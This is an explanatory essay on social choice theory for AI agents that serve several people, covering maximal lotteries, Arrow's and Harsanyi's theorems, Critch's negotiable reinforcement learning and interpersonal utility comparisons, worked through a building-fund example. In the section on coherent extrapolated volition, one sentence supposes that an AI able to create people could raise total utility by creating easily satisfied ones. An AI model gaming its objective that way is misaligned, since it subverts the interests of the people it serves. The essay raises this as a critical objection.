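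The case for maximal lotteries is that they behave consistently when the voters or the options change. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove that, given some mild background conditions, no other rule meets both of these requirements:

- If two separate groups would each accept the same lottery, so does the combined group.
- Adding variants of one option doesn't change the probabilities of the others, and the variants share their probability as they would if they were the only options.

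No rule that avoids lotteries can meet both. Adding the three worse lifts would leave the garden's probability unchanged, but adding a genuinely different option can still have odd effects. If the three residents choose only between gym and library, the gym wins for certain. Adding the workshop raises the library's chance from 0 to 1/3. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses this effect to show that maximal lotteries violate a condition called regularity.

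Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing a president by lottery would be highly controversial. They think lotteries suit frequent, small decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch, and note that the probabilities could instead be treated as shares of time or money. The residents could, for example, divide the room's week equally between three uses. Language models already generate text partly at random, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a training objective whose solution is a maximal lottery over replies. A later section discusses this approach.

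Random choice does not protect minorities, though. If one option beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. Khalaf and colleagues applied the rule to votes from LMArena, a site where people compare AI models' answers. The lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average, even though that model did much worse with users of some languages. A lottery designed to do as well as possible for the worst-served language group spread its probability over four models.

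### What the rankings leave out

In the building fund, the Borda rule, Split Cycle and the maximal lottery all pick the majority winner, the roof garden, and Ada gets nothing. All three rules would still pick it if the lift were worth 1,000 points to her, because her ranking would be the same.

Majority vote between two options maximises total utility if everyone has the same amount at stake. When the stakes differ, each vote needs a weight proportional to the voter's stake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of social choice. In the choice between the lift and the garden, Ada's vote then has a weight of 100 and Ben's and Cleo's votes have a combined weight of 70, so the lift wins.

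Defenders of rankings reply that nobody can verify those weights. Maskin observes that if Ada says she prefers the lift to the garden, we can offer her the choice and see which she takes, but no similar experiment shows how strongly she prefers it. He argues that the lotteries used to produce the residents' utilities test their attitude to risk, which has doubtful moral relevance when the options themselves involve no risk. People would also have more reason to exaggerate if the strength of their preferences counted. A later section covers this problem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on false reports of rankings.

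This is a good argument against taking Ada's 100 points at face value, but a weaker one for ignoring the strength of preferences, because uncertainty about the residents' stakes doesn't show that they are equal. Offering the choice is also hard to use as a test in practice, since the agent can't build a lift and a garden just to check which Ada would pick.

### What the theorem means for AI

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule that uses only rankings can meet all five conditions for every possible set of rankings. On a particular set, such as the building fund's, majority vote may still give a consistent ranking. The theorem therefore does not prove that an AI system cannot serve several people well, but it gives a designer who wants to use rankings alone a reason to find out which condition the system breaks and when.

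A rule that receives more information than rankings can escape Arrow's theorem. If the residents' points are comparable, the utilitarian sum always gives a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It also compares the lift with the garden using only the residents' points for those two projects. Even grades such as "good" or "bad" can be enough if everyone uses them in the same way. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left out this possibility.

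However, knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Amartya Sen's proof that the impossibility remains if utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people. An agent that knew which gambles Ada, Ben and Cleo would each accept, but could not compare Ada's points with Ben's, would face the same impossibility as one that had only their rankings.

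## Adding up utilities, with shared and with conflicting beliefs

An agent that knows which gambles each resident would accept can still use a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). An agent that handles risk consistently, and is indifferent whenever everyone it serves is indifferent, must act as if it were adding up their utilities, each multiplied by some weight. This doesn't contradict Arrow, because his conditions link a rule's results across different possible sets of rankings, while Harsanyi considers one fixed set of preferences.

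Utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill had argued for maximising total well-being but took the adding up for granted. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) therefore call Harsanyi's work a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory.

### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
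- The agent's preferences satisfy them too.
- *Pareto indifference*: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent.

The first two of the four axioms are that the person or agent can compare any two lotteries and that these comparisons are transitive. The third, independence, is that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others doesn't change which of them is better. The fourth, continuity, is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

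Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates the conclusion for AI agents. The agent's utility W must have the form

W = c + w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where each U is one person's utility, each w is a fixed weight, and c is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use pieces of fruit to prove the two-person case, and their argument also works for the building example. Suppose the agent can buy Ada a powered door, Ben a bike rack, both or neither. Ada and Ben each care only about their own item and get 50 points from it. We set the agent's utility for buying neither at 0.

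1. Compare two plans that depend on a fair coin. Under the first, heads means both items and tails means neither. Under the second, heads means only the door and tails means only the rack. Ada has a 50% chance of her door under either plan, and Ben has a 50% chance of his rack. Both are indifferent, so the agent must be too.
2. The agent maximises expected utility, so ½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(door) + ½W(rack). Since W(neither) is 0, W(both) = W(door) + W(rack). The agent's utility for helping both people is the sum of its utilities for helping each one alone.
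3. Suppose a cheaper door handle is exactly as good for Ada as a 40% chance of the powered door, so she gets 20 points from it. Ben doesn't care which of these she gets. The agent must therefore be indifferent as well, and W(handle) = 0.4 × W(door). Its utility rises in proportion to Ada's, and by the same reasoning it rises in proportion to Ben's.
4. Together, these steps give W = w₁ × Ada's utility + w₂ × Ben's utility, where w₁ is W(door)/50 and w₂ is W(rack)/50.

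A rule that doesn't add utilities can go wrong in step 1. Suppose the agent maximises the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off. The first plan scores 25, because the worst-off person gets 50 on heads and 0 on tails. The second scores 0, because somebody always gets nothing. If the second plan also gave Ada and Ben a bonus of 5 points each, however the coin lands, both would prefer it, because each would expect 30 points instead of 25. But the agent would score it at 5 and pick the first plan.

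The agent could avoid this by working out each person's expected utility first and then maximising the lowest. It would then prefer tossing a coin between the door and the rack to buying either for certain, which violates the independence axiom. The economist Peter Diamond thought a fair agent might be right to prefer the coin toss, and a later section discusses this objection.

### What the theorem leaves open

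The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights, and in the building fund they determine which project has the highest weighted total. If Ada has a weight of 1 and Ben and Cleo each have a weight of w, the lift wins when w is below 1.375, insulation wins when w is between 1.375 and 1.5, and the roof garden wins when w is above 1.5. An agent could build any of the three and still satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

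The weights don't have to be positive. An agent devoted to making Ada miserable would satisfy Pareto indifference, because it would be indifferent whenever she was. A stronger condition rules this out by requiring the agent to prefer any lottery that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Pitis keeps the weaker condition so that the agent may choose the opposite of what a sociopath wants when everyone else is indifferent.

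Equal weights are not a neutral default either, because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit. Doubling all of Ada's numbers has the same effect as doubling her weight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk choose the units so that the scales already include the weights, which reduces the formula to a plain sum. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until somebody has made the scales comparable, which is the subject of the next section.

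The theorem requires the weights to stay the same from one decision to the next. If a designer instead gives people more weight on the matters that concern them most, the agent can go against a preference that everyone shares. A comment on the forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives an example. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. If the agent doubles Bob's weight for prostate cancer and Alice's for breast cancer, the prostate cure scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cure 30 + 150 = 180. The agent picks the prostate cure, although both people prefer the breast cure.

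### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed that the theorem supported utilitarianism. Amartya Sen disagreed, and the economist John Weymark later developed Sen's objection. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote Sen as saying that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", and separate two points in the critique.

Sen's point is that these utilities describe choices between lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose a reliable meter could measure the residents' welfare, and all three turned out to be cautious, with utilities equal to ten times the square root of their welfare:

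| Project | Utility: Ada, Ben, Cleo | Total utility | Welfare: Ada, Ben, Cleo | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100, 10, 40 | 150 | 100, 1, 16 | 117 |
| Insulation | 45, 45, 45 | 135 | 20.25, 20.25, 20.25 | 60.75 |
| Roof garden | 0, 60, 60 | 120 | 0, 36, 36 | 72 |

Insulation has higher total utility than the garden but lower total welfare. An agent that added up these utilities would be adding up square roots of welfare, so it would favour people with little welfare. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, a rival of utilitarianism.

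Weymark argues that even adding utilities depends on a convention. The preferences behind the table determine how each person ranks lotteries, and we could represent the same ranking by, for example, the cube of that person's expected utility. The agent would make the same choices, but its formula would no longer be a weighted sum of the numbers.

Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by imagining a traditional utilitarian who has the welfare meter and ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. Suppose this person also wants to rank lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, the ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the residents' utilities. Total welfare and this weighted sum must rank all riskless outcomes the same way. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if the possible outcomes are varied enough, this is possible only if each person's utility is a straight-line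 function of their welfare. A square root is not a straight-line function, so a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions can't accept the table above. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

The reply works against utilitarians who accept the conditions, but a utilitarian could reject one of them. The three cautious residents would all prefer 36 units of welfare for certain to a coin toss between 0 and 100, because the certain option gives each of them a utility of 60 and the toss gives an expected utility of 50. The toss has the higher expected welfare, 50 units each, so a utilitarian who cares only about welfare could choose it against everyone's wishes. The theorem does not settle whether that is acceptable, which is a moral question about whose attitude to risk should count.

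The philosopher Hilary Greaves makes a more radical reply in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, calling the critique "a semantic storm in a teacup". Greaves argues that words such as "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one. People could say that insulation left Ada better off than the garden did, but whether it took her 20% or 45% of the way to the lift had no definite answer. If so, Harsanyi was proposing one way to make a vague word precise, not confusing utility with some other quantity.

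If the agent's job is to satisfy preferences, as Russell proposes, the dispute matters little, because the utilities describe exactly those preferences. It matters more if the agent is supposed to promote welfare, because Ada's 45 points for insulation might reflect her dislike of gambling as much as the warmth of her flat.

### The theorem in debates about a powerful AI

The forum post with the cancer example applies Harsanyi's theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. The post argues that such an AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, because any other consistent goal could lead it to a choice that everyone thinks is worse. It also rejects a separate bonus for equality, because people's utilities already reflect their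 aversion to risk and the bonus could make the AI overrule a unanimous preference.

Commenters replied that anyone who dislikes this conclusion can reject a premise. One premise is that the population and its preferences are fixed. An AI that could create people might raise total utility by creating people who are easy to satisfy.

Another commenter doubted that a fair AI would maximise expected utility at all. Imagine two people, one of whom wants the universe turned into paperclips and the other into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. A coin toss gives each a 50% chance, so both prefer it to fighting. Choosing either outcome for certain would leave the other person worse off than fighting. An AI that never leaves anyone worse off than fighting must therefore prefer the coin toss to both certain outcomes, but an expected-utility maximiser cannot have that preference.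 The two people could toss the coin first and then build an AI that serves only the winner, but the fairness would then come from their agreement and not from the AI.

Harsanyi's theorem is therefore a good test of a proposed rule. If the rule is not a weighted sum of utilities, its designer should be able to say which of the theorem's conditions it violates and why that is acceptable.

### When people disagree about the facts

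So far, everyone has agreed on the probabilities. Now suppose Ada thinks the coin in step 1 of the proof has a 90% chance of landing heads, and Ben thinks it has a 10% chance. Ben gets his rack on heads under the first plan, which he thinks gives him a 10% chance, and on tails under the second, which he thinks gives him a 90% chance. He is no longer indifferent between the plans, so the proof fails.

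In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch worked out what replaces the fixed sum when a machine makes a series of decisions for two people with different beliefs. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) added an experiment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. Both papers look for a plan that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other plan is better for one person without being worse for the other, when each person judges the plans by their own beliefs.

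In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 30 points from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour, but each expects to gain by betting on it. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points, compared with 20 from splitting the cake.

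A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this plan. If Alice's share of the weight is more than two-thirds, she always gets the whole cake. If it is less than one-third, Bob always gets it, and in between the robot always splits it. The colour makes no difference, and at least one of them expects less than 27. Critch proves that at least one of them still expects less than 27 at the exact boundaries, where the robot could use the colour to break ties.

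### How the weights shift

Critch's formula tells the machine which action to take at each step. It should choose the action *a* that makes

w₁ × P₁(what it has observed) × E₁[U₁ if it does *a*] + w₂ × P₂(what it has observed) × E₂[U₂ if it does *a*]

as large as possible. The w's are the weights agreed at the start. P₁ is the probability that the first person's original beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given the actions it took. E₁ is that person's expected utility, calculated from their own beliefs after taking the observations into account. Because this depends on what the machine will do later, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, which makes it a *recursion*.

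The machine therefore evaluates each person's interests using that person's own beliefs, and gives more weight over time to whoever better predicted its observations. Suppose Ada and Ben start with equal weights. Ada gives rain tomorrow a 90% chance, and Ben gives it 10%. If it rains, Ada's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each by their total gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. After three rainy days with the same independent forecasts each day, Ada would have more than 99.8% of the weight.

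Leave Cleo out and apply these weights to the building fund:

| Project | Weighted total if it rains | Weighted total if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 91 | 19 |
| Insulation | 45 | 45 |
| Roof garden | 6 | 54 |

The choice between the lift and the garden now depends on the weather, although the weather doesn't affect the value of either. Ada expects 90 points from this plan and Ben expects 55, so both prefer it to insulation, which would give them 45 each.

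The formula follows from treating the disagreement as uncertainty about which of two worlds the machine is in. Imagine that a hidden coin, biased according to the starting weights, decides between a world where Ada's beliefs are true and only her utility counts, and one where Ben's beliefs are true and only his utility counts. Critch shows that every Pareto-optimal plan is the best plan for some coin of this kind. As evidence arrives, the machine updates the probability of each world by the ordinary rules of probability, and these probabilities become the new weights. If Ada and Ben share all their beliefs, no observation makes either world more likely, so the weights stay fixed and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

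The weights agreed at the start may also need to change when people agree on every fact but differ in patience. Pitis describes an agent that combines two goals. Play is worth 0.5 a day but loses half its value with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 a day and loses a tenth. Playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.20, working from the start is worth 3.00, and playing forever is worth 1.00. If the agent repeats the calculation each morning with the original weights, it always plays today and plans to start work tomorrow, so it plays forever. To keep to its plan, it must remember how much time has passed or what it has already done. The same problem could arise with a robot shared by a patient person and an impatient one.

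### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the idea in FrozenLake, a simple simulated grid on which an agent moves from square to square. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery and would make moves fail 20% of the time.

On ice that wasn't slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move was a little more likely under the first principal's beliefs, so the second principal's weight fell relative to the first's. After eight successful moves in a row, it was about 17% of its starting value (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), and the agent turned towards goal 1. On slippery ice, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

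The researchers also asked how the losing principal's expectations would change along the way, since a disappointed party might end the cooperation. They ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path, using the loser's beliefs. On the ice that wasn't slippery, the second principal would have remained optimistic until the agent turned, and then expected much less. On the slippery ice, the first principal would have known after one move that it had lost. The experiment confirms that the formula works as intended in a tiny world. It had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would honour such a deal after losing. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, accept that the benefits depend on the parties' willingness to honour the deal.

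### Agreement for contradictory reasons

The argument for shifting weights relies on the Pareto condition. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, so a robot that splits the cake seems to deny them something they both want. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argued that such agreement should not count. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) calls unanimity *spurious* when people prefer the same option for different reasons. An article about his work, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

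Mongin argues, without assuming that anyone is irrational, that a preference alone gives an outside decision-maker no reason to act, because it may rest on mere taste or overlook important effects. The justification must come from the reasons behind the preference. If Alice favors the bet because she thinks the cake will probably look red, and Bob favors it because he thinks it probably won't, their reasons cannot jointly support it.

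The bet is better for Alice than half a cake only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and better for Bob only if it is below one-third. No probability meets both conditions, so anyone who settled on a probability for red would conclude that at least one of them was making a mistake.

In 2004 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a narrower Pareto condition, which applies only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They showed that under this condition the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and, separately, its beliefs are a weighted average of their beliefs. With equal weights, an agent serving Ada and Ben would put the chance of rain at 50%. The weather plan would then have an expected total of 85 points, against 110 for the lift, so the agent would build the lift whatever the weather.

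Pitis points out that if the agent knows more than the people it serves, the bet-settling plan is worse for the group than it needs to be, and suggests trying to unify the probabilities. For example, if the robot already knows that the cake will look red, offering the bet amounts to giving Alice the cake while letting Bob think he has a good chance of getting it.

Critch's best defence is that the parties may have to agree before a shared system can exist. *New paper*, an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Critch worked, expresses the hope that more attractive deals would encourage AI developers to cooperate instead of racing each other. Two companies that each expect to win a bet may sign a contract that they would refuse without the bet. Mongin's objection shows that not all of their optimism can be justified, but if the alternative is a dangerous race, a deal based on a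 mistake might still leave both better off.

### Is it fair to lose influence for being wrong?

People who knowingly make a bet usually have little cause to complain when they lose. Under Critch's assumptions, the shared machine resembles such a bet because both people know the plan and each other's beliefs, and still disagree. Few users of a shared AI system would meet those conditions; Ada, for example, might never learn that her lift depended on a weather forecast.

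The method also favours people who start with better information. If a landlord has seen the contractors' reports and the tenants haven't, the landlord will predict the agent's observations better and gain control over the building. Critch recognises this problem and suggests that people might trade some influence for information, but leaves the method of exchange to future work.

Pareto optimality also doesn't guarantee a fair starting point, since a machine that serves only one of two people is Pareto optimal too. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fairer result. Another reviewer thought the method would encourage people to report their beliefs accurately, but Critch lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem.

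Shifting weights therefore suit a contract between well-informed parties who can walk away, such as companies or governments, but they are a poor default for residents or chatbot users who never agreed to gamble. If Ben forecasts the weather badly, the agent has good reason to trust his forecasts less, but they don't affect how much a warm flat matters to him. For people like him, the agent should combine the evidence about the facts and keep the weights on their interests fixed. It will then sometimes refuse a bet that both residents want, but they can still make it with their own money.

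## Comparing one person's gain with another's

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights on people's interests, so somebody has to choose them, even if the agent then keeps them fixed. The residents' table treats a point as the same size for Ada, Ben and Cleo. The gambles used to set the numbers can't justify this, because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary.

A natural alternative is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst project gets 0 and their best gets 1:

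| Project | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Rescaled total | Original total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 150 |
| Insulation | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 135 |
| Roof garden | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 120 |

Rescaling reverses the order of the projects, although nobody has changed their mind about any project or gamble. Ben's utilities originally covered half of Ada's range and Cleo's covered a fifth, so rescaling has the same effect as keeping the original numbers and giving Ben a weight of 2 and Cleo a weight of 5.

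### Do such comparisons mean anything?

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons between one person's gain and another's have no scientific basis. Hammond's chapter *Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1991) opens with a passage describing them as "more like judgments of value" than verifiable facts. Arrow, who had called such comparisons meaningless, later said of utilities, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to compare their units of utility. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) quotes the last two remarks and tries to supply such a thing.

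Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames scepticism about comparing people's gains on logical positivism, a philosophical fashion of the early twentieth century which held that a statement means something only if observation can verify it. Pearce objects that this standard would also make it meaningless to ask whether another person has feelings. He imagines choosing between two options for five small children, four of whom prefer the first option and one the second. The chooser then learns that the first option gives the four children 1,001 toys to choose from instead of 1,000, while the fifth child, who is fatally ill, will be treated only under the second. No child's ranking has changed, but almost anyone would now switch to the second option.

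A sceptic could answer that the messenger described the options, not how strongly anyone preferred one to another. Pearce accepts this, but points out that the description matters because it changes our estimate of what each option would be like for each child.

Harsanyi replied that people make these comparisons all the time, for example when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He thought they rely on a *similarity postulate*: once we allow for known differences in taste, education and so on, we can reasonably assume that other people react to things much as we do. No experiment can prove this, just as none can prove that other people have minds. However, the postulate is least helpful where people differ most. Ben, for example, may badly misjudge what a lift would mean to someone who uses a wheelchair.

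Amartya Sen showed that rough comparisons can be enough. His example is Nero, who according to legend burned Rome. We can be unsure how to compare any two Romans and still be confident that Nero gained less than the others lost in total. In what Sen called *partial comparability*, the agent considers a range of possible weights and accepts a conclusion if it holds for all of them. In the building, an agent could choose the lift without knowing the exact weights if it was confident that Ben's and Cleo's were both below the earlier threshold of 1.375 times Ada's.

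Robbins was right that people's choices alone can't show how one person's gain compares with another's. But information about the children's illness, or about how Ada gets to her flat, makes some comparisons much more reasonable than others. The agent has to make some comparisons to spend the fund, even if they are partly value judgments, as Robbins thought.

### Levels and differences

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, assume that some comparisons are true, and distinguish two kinds. A comparison of *levels* concerns who is better off. In a companion paper, they write that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. A comparison of *differences* concerns who gains or loses more. For example, if Donald gives $5 to buy a mosquito net, he loses less than the child who receives it can expect to gain.

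Sen classified aggregation rules by which of these comparisons they need. Each class corresponds to a set of changes that an agent could make to the numbers without losing any information it is entitled to use:

| What the agent can compare between people | Changes that make no difference | Rules it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither levels nor differences | Rescaling each person's utilities separately | Majority vote, Borda rule |
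| Levels only | Applying the same order-preserving change to everyone's utilities | Maximin |
| Differences only | Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, and adding a separate constant for each person | Utilitarian sum |
| Both | Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, and adding the same constant for everyone | Utilitarian sum, maximin and mixtures of the two |

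Suppose the agent in the building fund example adds 50 to each of Ada's utilities. The differences between projects stay the same, so the lift still has the highest total. But maximin switches from insulation, which leaves Ben and Cleo at 45, to the garden, which leaves nobody below 50. If the agent instead replaces everyone's utilities with their square roots, all comparisons of levels stay the same, so maximin still picks insulation. But insulation now also has the highest total, 20.1 against the lift's 19.5.

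An auditor should therefore ask for different evidence depending on the rule. To justify choosing the lift by the sum, a designer has to show that Ada would gain more from it than Ben and Cleo together would lose. To justify a choice by maximin, the designer has to show who would be worst off under each project, which depends on the rest of the residents' lives as well as on the fund.

### The utility monster

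Even a perfect scale could lead to disturbing results. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. A utilitarian would have to give it everything. Suppose a fourth resident, Max, would gain 1,000 points from a private music studio that is worthless to the others. Maximizing total points would mean spending the fund on Max this year and every later year in which he had a similar project.

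One response is to limit how much anyone's preferences can count. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mention the possibility that it might be fairer to scale preferences down before adding them, even if some people really do have stronger preferences. Rescaling everyone to the same range stops Max from dominating, but it also makes Ada's need for a lift count no more than Cleo's mild preference for a garden. An expensive taste and an urgent need both appear as large numbers, so rescaling can't distinguish between them.

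Another response is to keep an accurate scale and change the rule, so that gains count for less when they go to someone who is already well off. This would limit Max's influence without penalising Ada, provided the agent can compare how well off people are as well as how much they would gain. The next section discusses such rules. A later section covers a different remedy for cases where Max is merely exaggerating.

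### Giving everyone the same range

The rescaling that reversed the building's result uses the formula

rescaled utility = (U − lowest U) / (highest U − lowest U)

for each person. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave the method its name and its best-known defence. They weakened Arrow's conditions and proved that, for preferences over lotteries, rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 and adding is the only rule that satisfies them. The main change is to independence of irrelevant alternatives: Dhillon and Mertens let the rule respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. Like Maskin, they argue that a rule can infer this strength from preferences only by looking at other options as well.

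The result can then depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a late-night bar in the courtyard. Ada gives it 0, the same as the garden, while Ben and Cleo each give it −40. Everyone's range is now 100 points, and the rescaled totals are 2.3 for the lift, 2.15 for insulation and 2.0 for the garden. Adding the bar, which nobody wants, has moved the lift from last place to first. Whoever draws up the list could exploit this.

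With only two options, the method becomes a majority vote, because everyone gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other. In Pearce's example, the four children with an extra toy would outvote the child who needs treatment. If an agent rescales for each decision, its choices can also form a cycle, as they did under majority vote with the spare room. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method that equalises a statistic of people's utilities separately for each decision can produce such a cycle.

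One recommendation is to rescale once, across all the decisions a person might face. If the scale for each child runs from a painful death to a wonderful life, one extra toy is worth almost nothing on it. This is much fairer but difficult, since hardly anyone could say where a roof garden falls on a scale covering everything that might ever happen to them. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the scale more generally as running from a "bad" option to a "good" one, usually the worst and the best. The designer could instead choose two familiar reference points, but this assumes that the distance between them is the same for everyone.

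### Giving everyone the same spread

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that equal ranges still give some people too much influence. Their examples mostly concern rival moral theories, but the argument also works for people. Suppose the residents will consider 100 proposals. Ben's scores are 1 for the 50 he likes and 0 for the 50 he dislikes. Ada's are 1 for one proposal, 0 for another, and close to 0.5 for the other 98. Both have the same range, but in nearly every decision Ada's preferences hardly count, while Ben's often count in full.

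The proposed solution is to equalise *variance*, a standard measure of how widely numbers are spread around their average:

rescaled utility = (U − average U) / standard deviation of U

where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. It is 0.5 for Ben and about 0.07 for Ada, so each of Ada's points would count about seven times as much as before, compared with Ben's.

The paper supports this with two mathematical arguments, which make the idea of an "equal say" precise in different ways:

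- Someone who is indifferent between all options has no influence on the result. The further a person's utilities are from complete indifference, the more influence they have. If we treat each person's utilities as a point in space and measure ordinary straight-line distance, equal influence requires equal variance. But if only the largest difference on any option counts as distance, it requires equal ranges.
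- A small increase in someone's weight will sometimes change the decision. If this should improve the expected result by the same amount for each person, judged on their own rescaled utilities, the only suitable method is again equal variance.

Equal variance applied to the three projects alone gives −1.07 for the lift, −0.16 for insulation and 1.23 for the garden, so Ada loses again. Applying it across all possible decisions would probably help her with the lift. But if Ada's disability means that she has a lot at stake in many decisions, her utilities are widely spread, and the method reduces her weight in all of them. An equal say is a reasonable aim when nobody knows whose stakes are higher, but it doesn't justify ignoring good evidence that Ada's are. The paper compares statistical methods with each other and leaves open whether any of them is better than a direct comparison.

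### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi also proposed a way to make comparisons out of preferences themselves. Ask someone to rank *extended alternatives*, such as being Ada, with Ada's tastes and body, in a building with a lift, or being Ben, with Ben's tastes, in a building with a roof garden. The answers compare levels. If the person also ranks lotteries over these alternatives, the method that produced Ada's utilities now puts everybody's lives on a single scale:

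V(being Ada with the lift), V(being Ben with the garden), and so on.

Ada's gain and Ben's loss are then in the same units, but different judges may give different answers. Harsanyi thought that fully informed people would all agree. He argued that any difference in their preferences must have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and that we can include those causes in the description of each life. The philosopher John Broome replied that this confuses the causes of a preference with what the preference is about.

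Greaves and Lederman illustrate the mistake with Broome's example of Olga, who values learning more than money, and Neil, who does the opposite. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves banking, even when each description includes the upbringing that produces that love. Neil would rather be the banker. They still disagree because Olga's actual upbringing shapes how she ranks these fuller descriptions.

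Combining such rankings is also harder than it looks. Suppose Ada and Ben each prefer plan W to plan Z for themselves. Suppose also that everyone, including both of them, would rather be Ada under Z than Ben under W, and rather be Ben under Z than Ada under W. If we respect each person's preferences about their own life as well as every unanimous judgment, we get a cycle:

1. Ada under W is better off than Ada under Z, by her own preference.
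2. Ada under Z is better off than Ben under W, because everyone agrees.
3. Ben under W is better off than Ben under Z, by his own preference.
4. Ben under Z is better off than Ada under W, because everyone agrees.

This can happen only if people disagree with each other's preferences about their own lives. Here, Ada must think that she would rather have Z if she were Ben and had his tastes. Greaves and Lederman conclude that anyone who wants to base comparisons on extended preferences has three options, all of them bad. They can allow such disagreement, but then they sometimes have to say that people are worse off with what they themselves prefer. They can require everyone to accept each person's ranking of their own possible lives but let people disagree about whether Olga's life is better than Neil's. If a comparison then counts only when no informed, rational person disputes it, one such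 person in a whole country can block it. Or they can define rational people as those whose preferences match the facts about who is better off, but this is circular, because those preferences were supposed to determine the facts.

The criticism is convincing against extended preferences as a definition of well-being, but imagining Ada's daily life can still give the agent or its designer useful evidence, especially if they ask Ada to correct what they imagine. Greaves and Lederman suggest two other approaches for people who base well-being on preferences. One looks for comparable structure within each person's ranking, as the rescaling methods do. The other accepts facts about how strongly people want things as basic, and the agent would still have to find a way to measure them.

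### Money, reported satisfaction and response times

**Money.** The agent could ask what each resident would pay for a project and add up the amounts. Money is easy to count, and what people are willing to pay also reflects their other needs. Suppose Ada would pay £2,000 to get the lift instead of the garden, and Ben and Cleo would each pay £1,500 to get the garden instead of the lift. The garden wins by £3,000 to £2,000. But if Ada is poor and each pound matters twice as much to her, the lift should win by the equivalent of £4,000 to £3,000. Greaves and Lederman make this criticism of economists who approved a policy whenever the winners could in principle compensate the losers. Those economists claimed to avoid comparing people's well-being, but in practice they assumed that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone.

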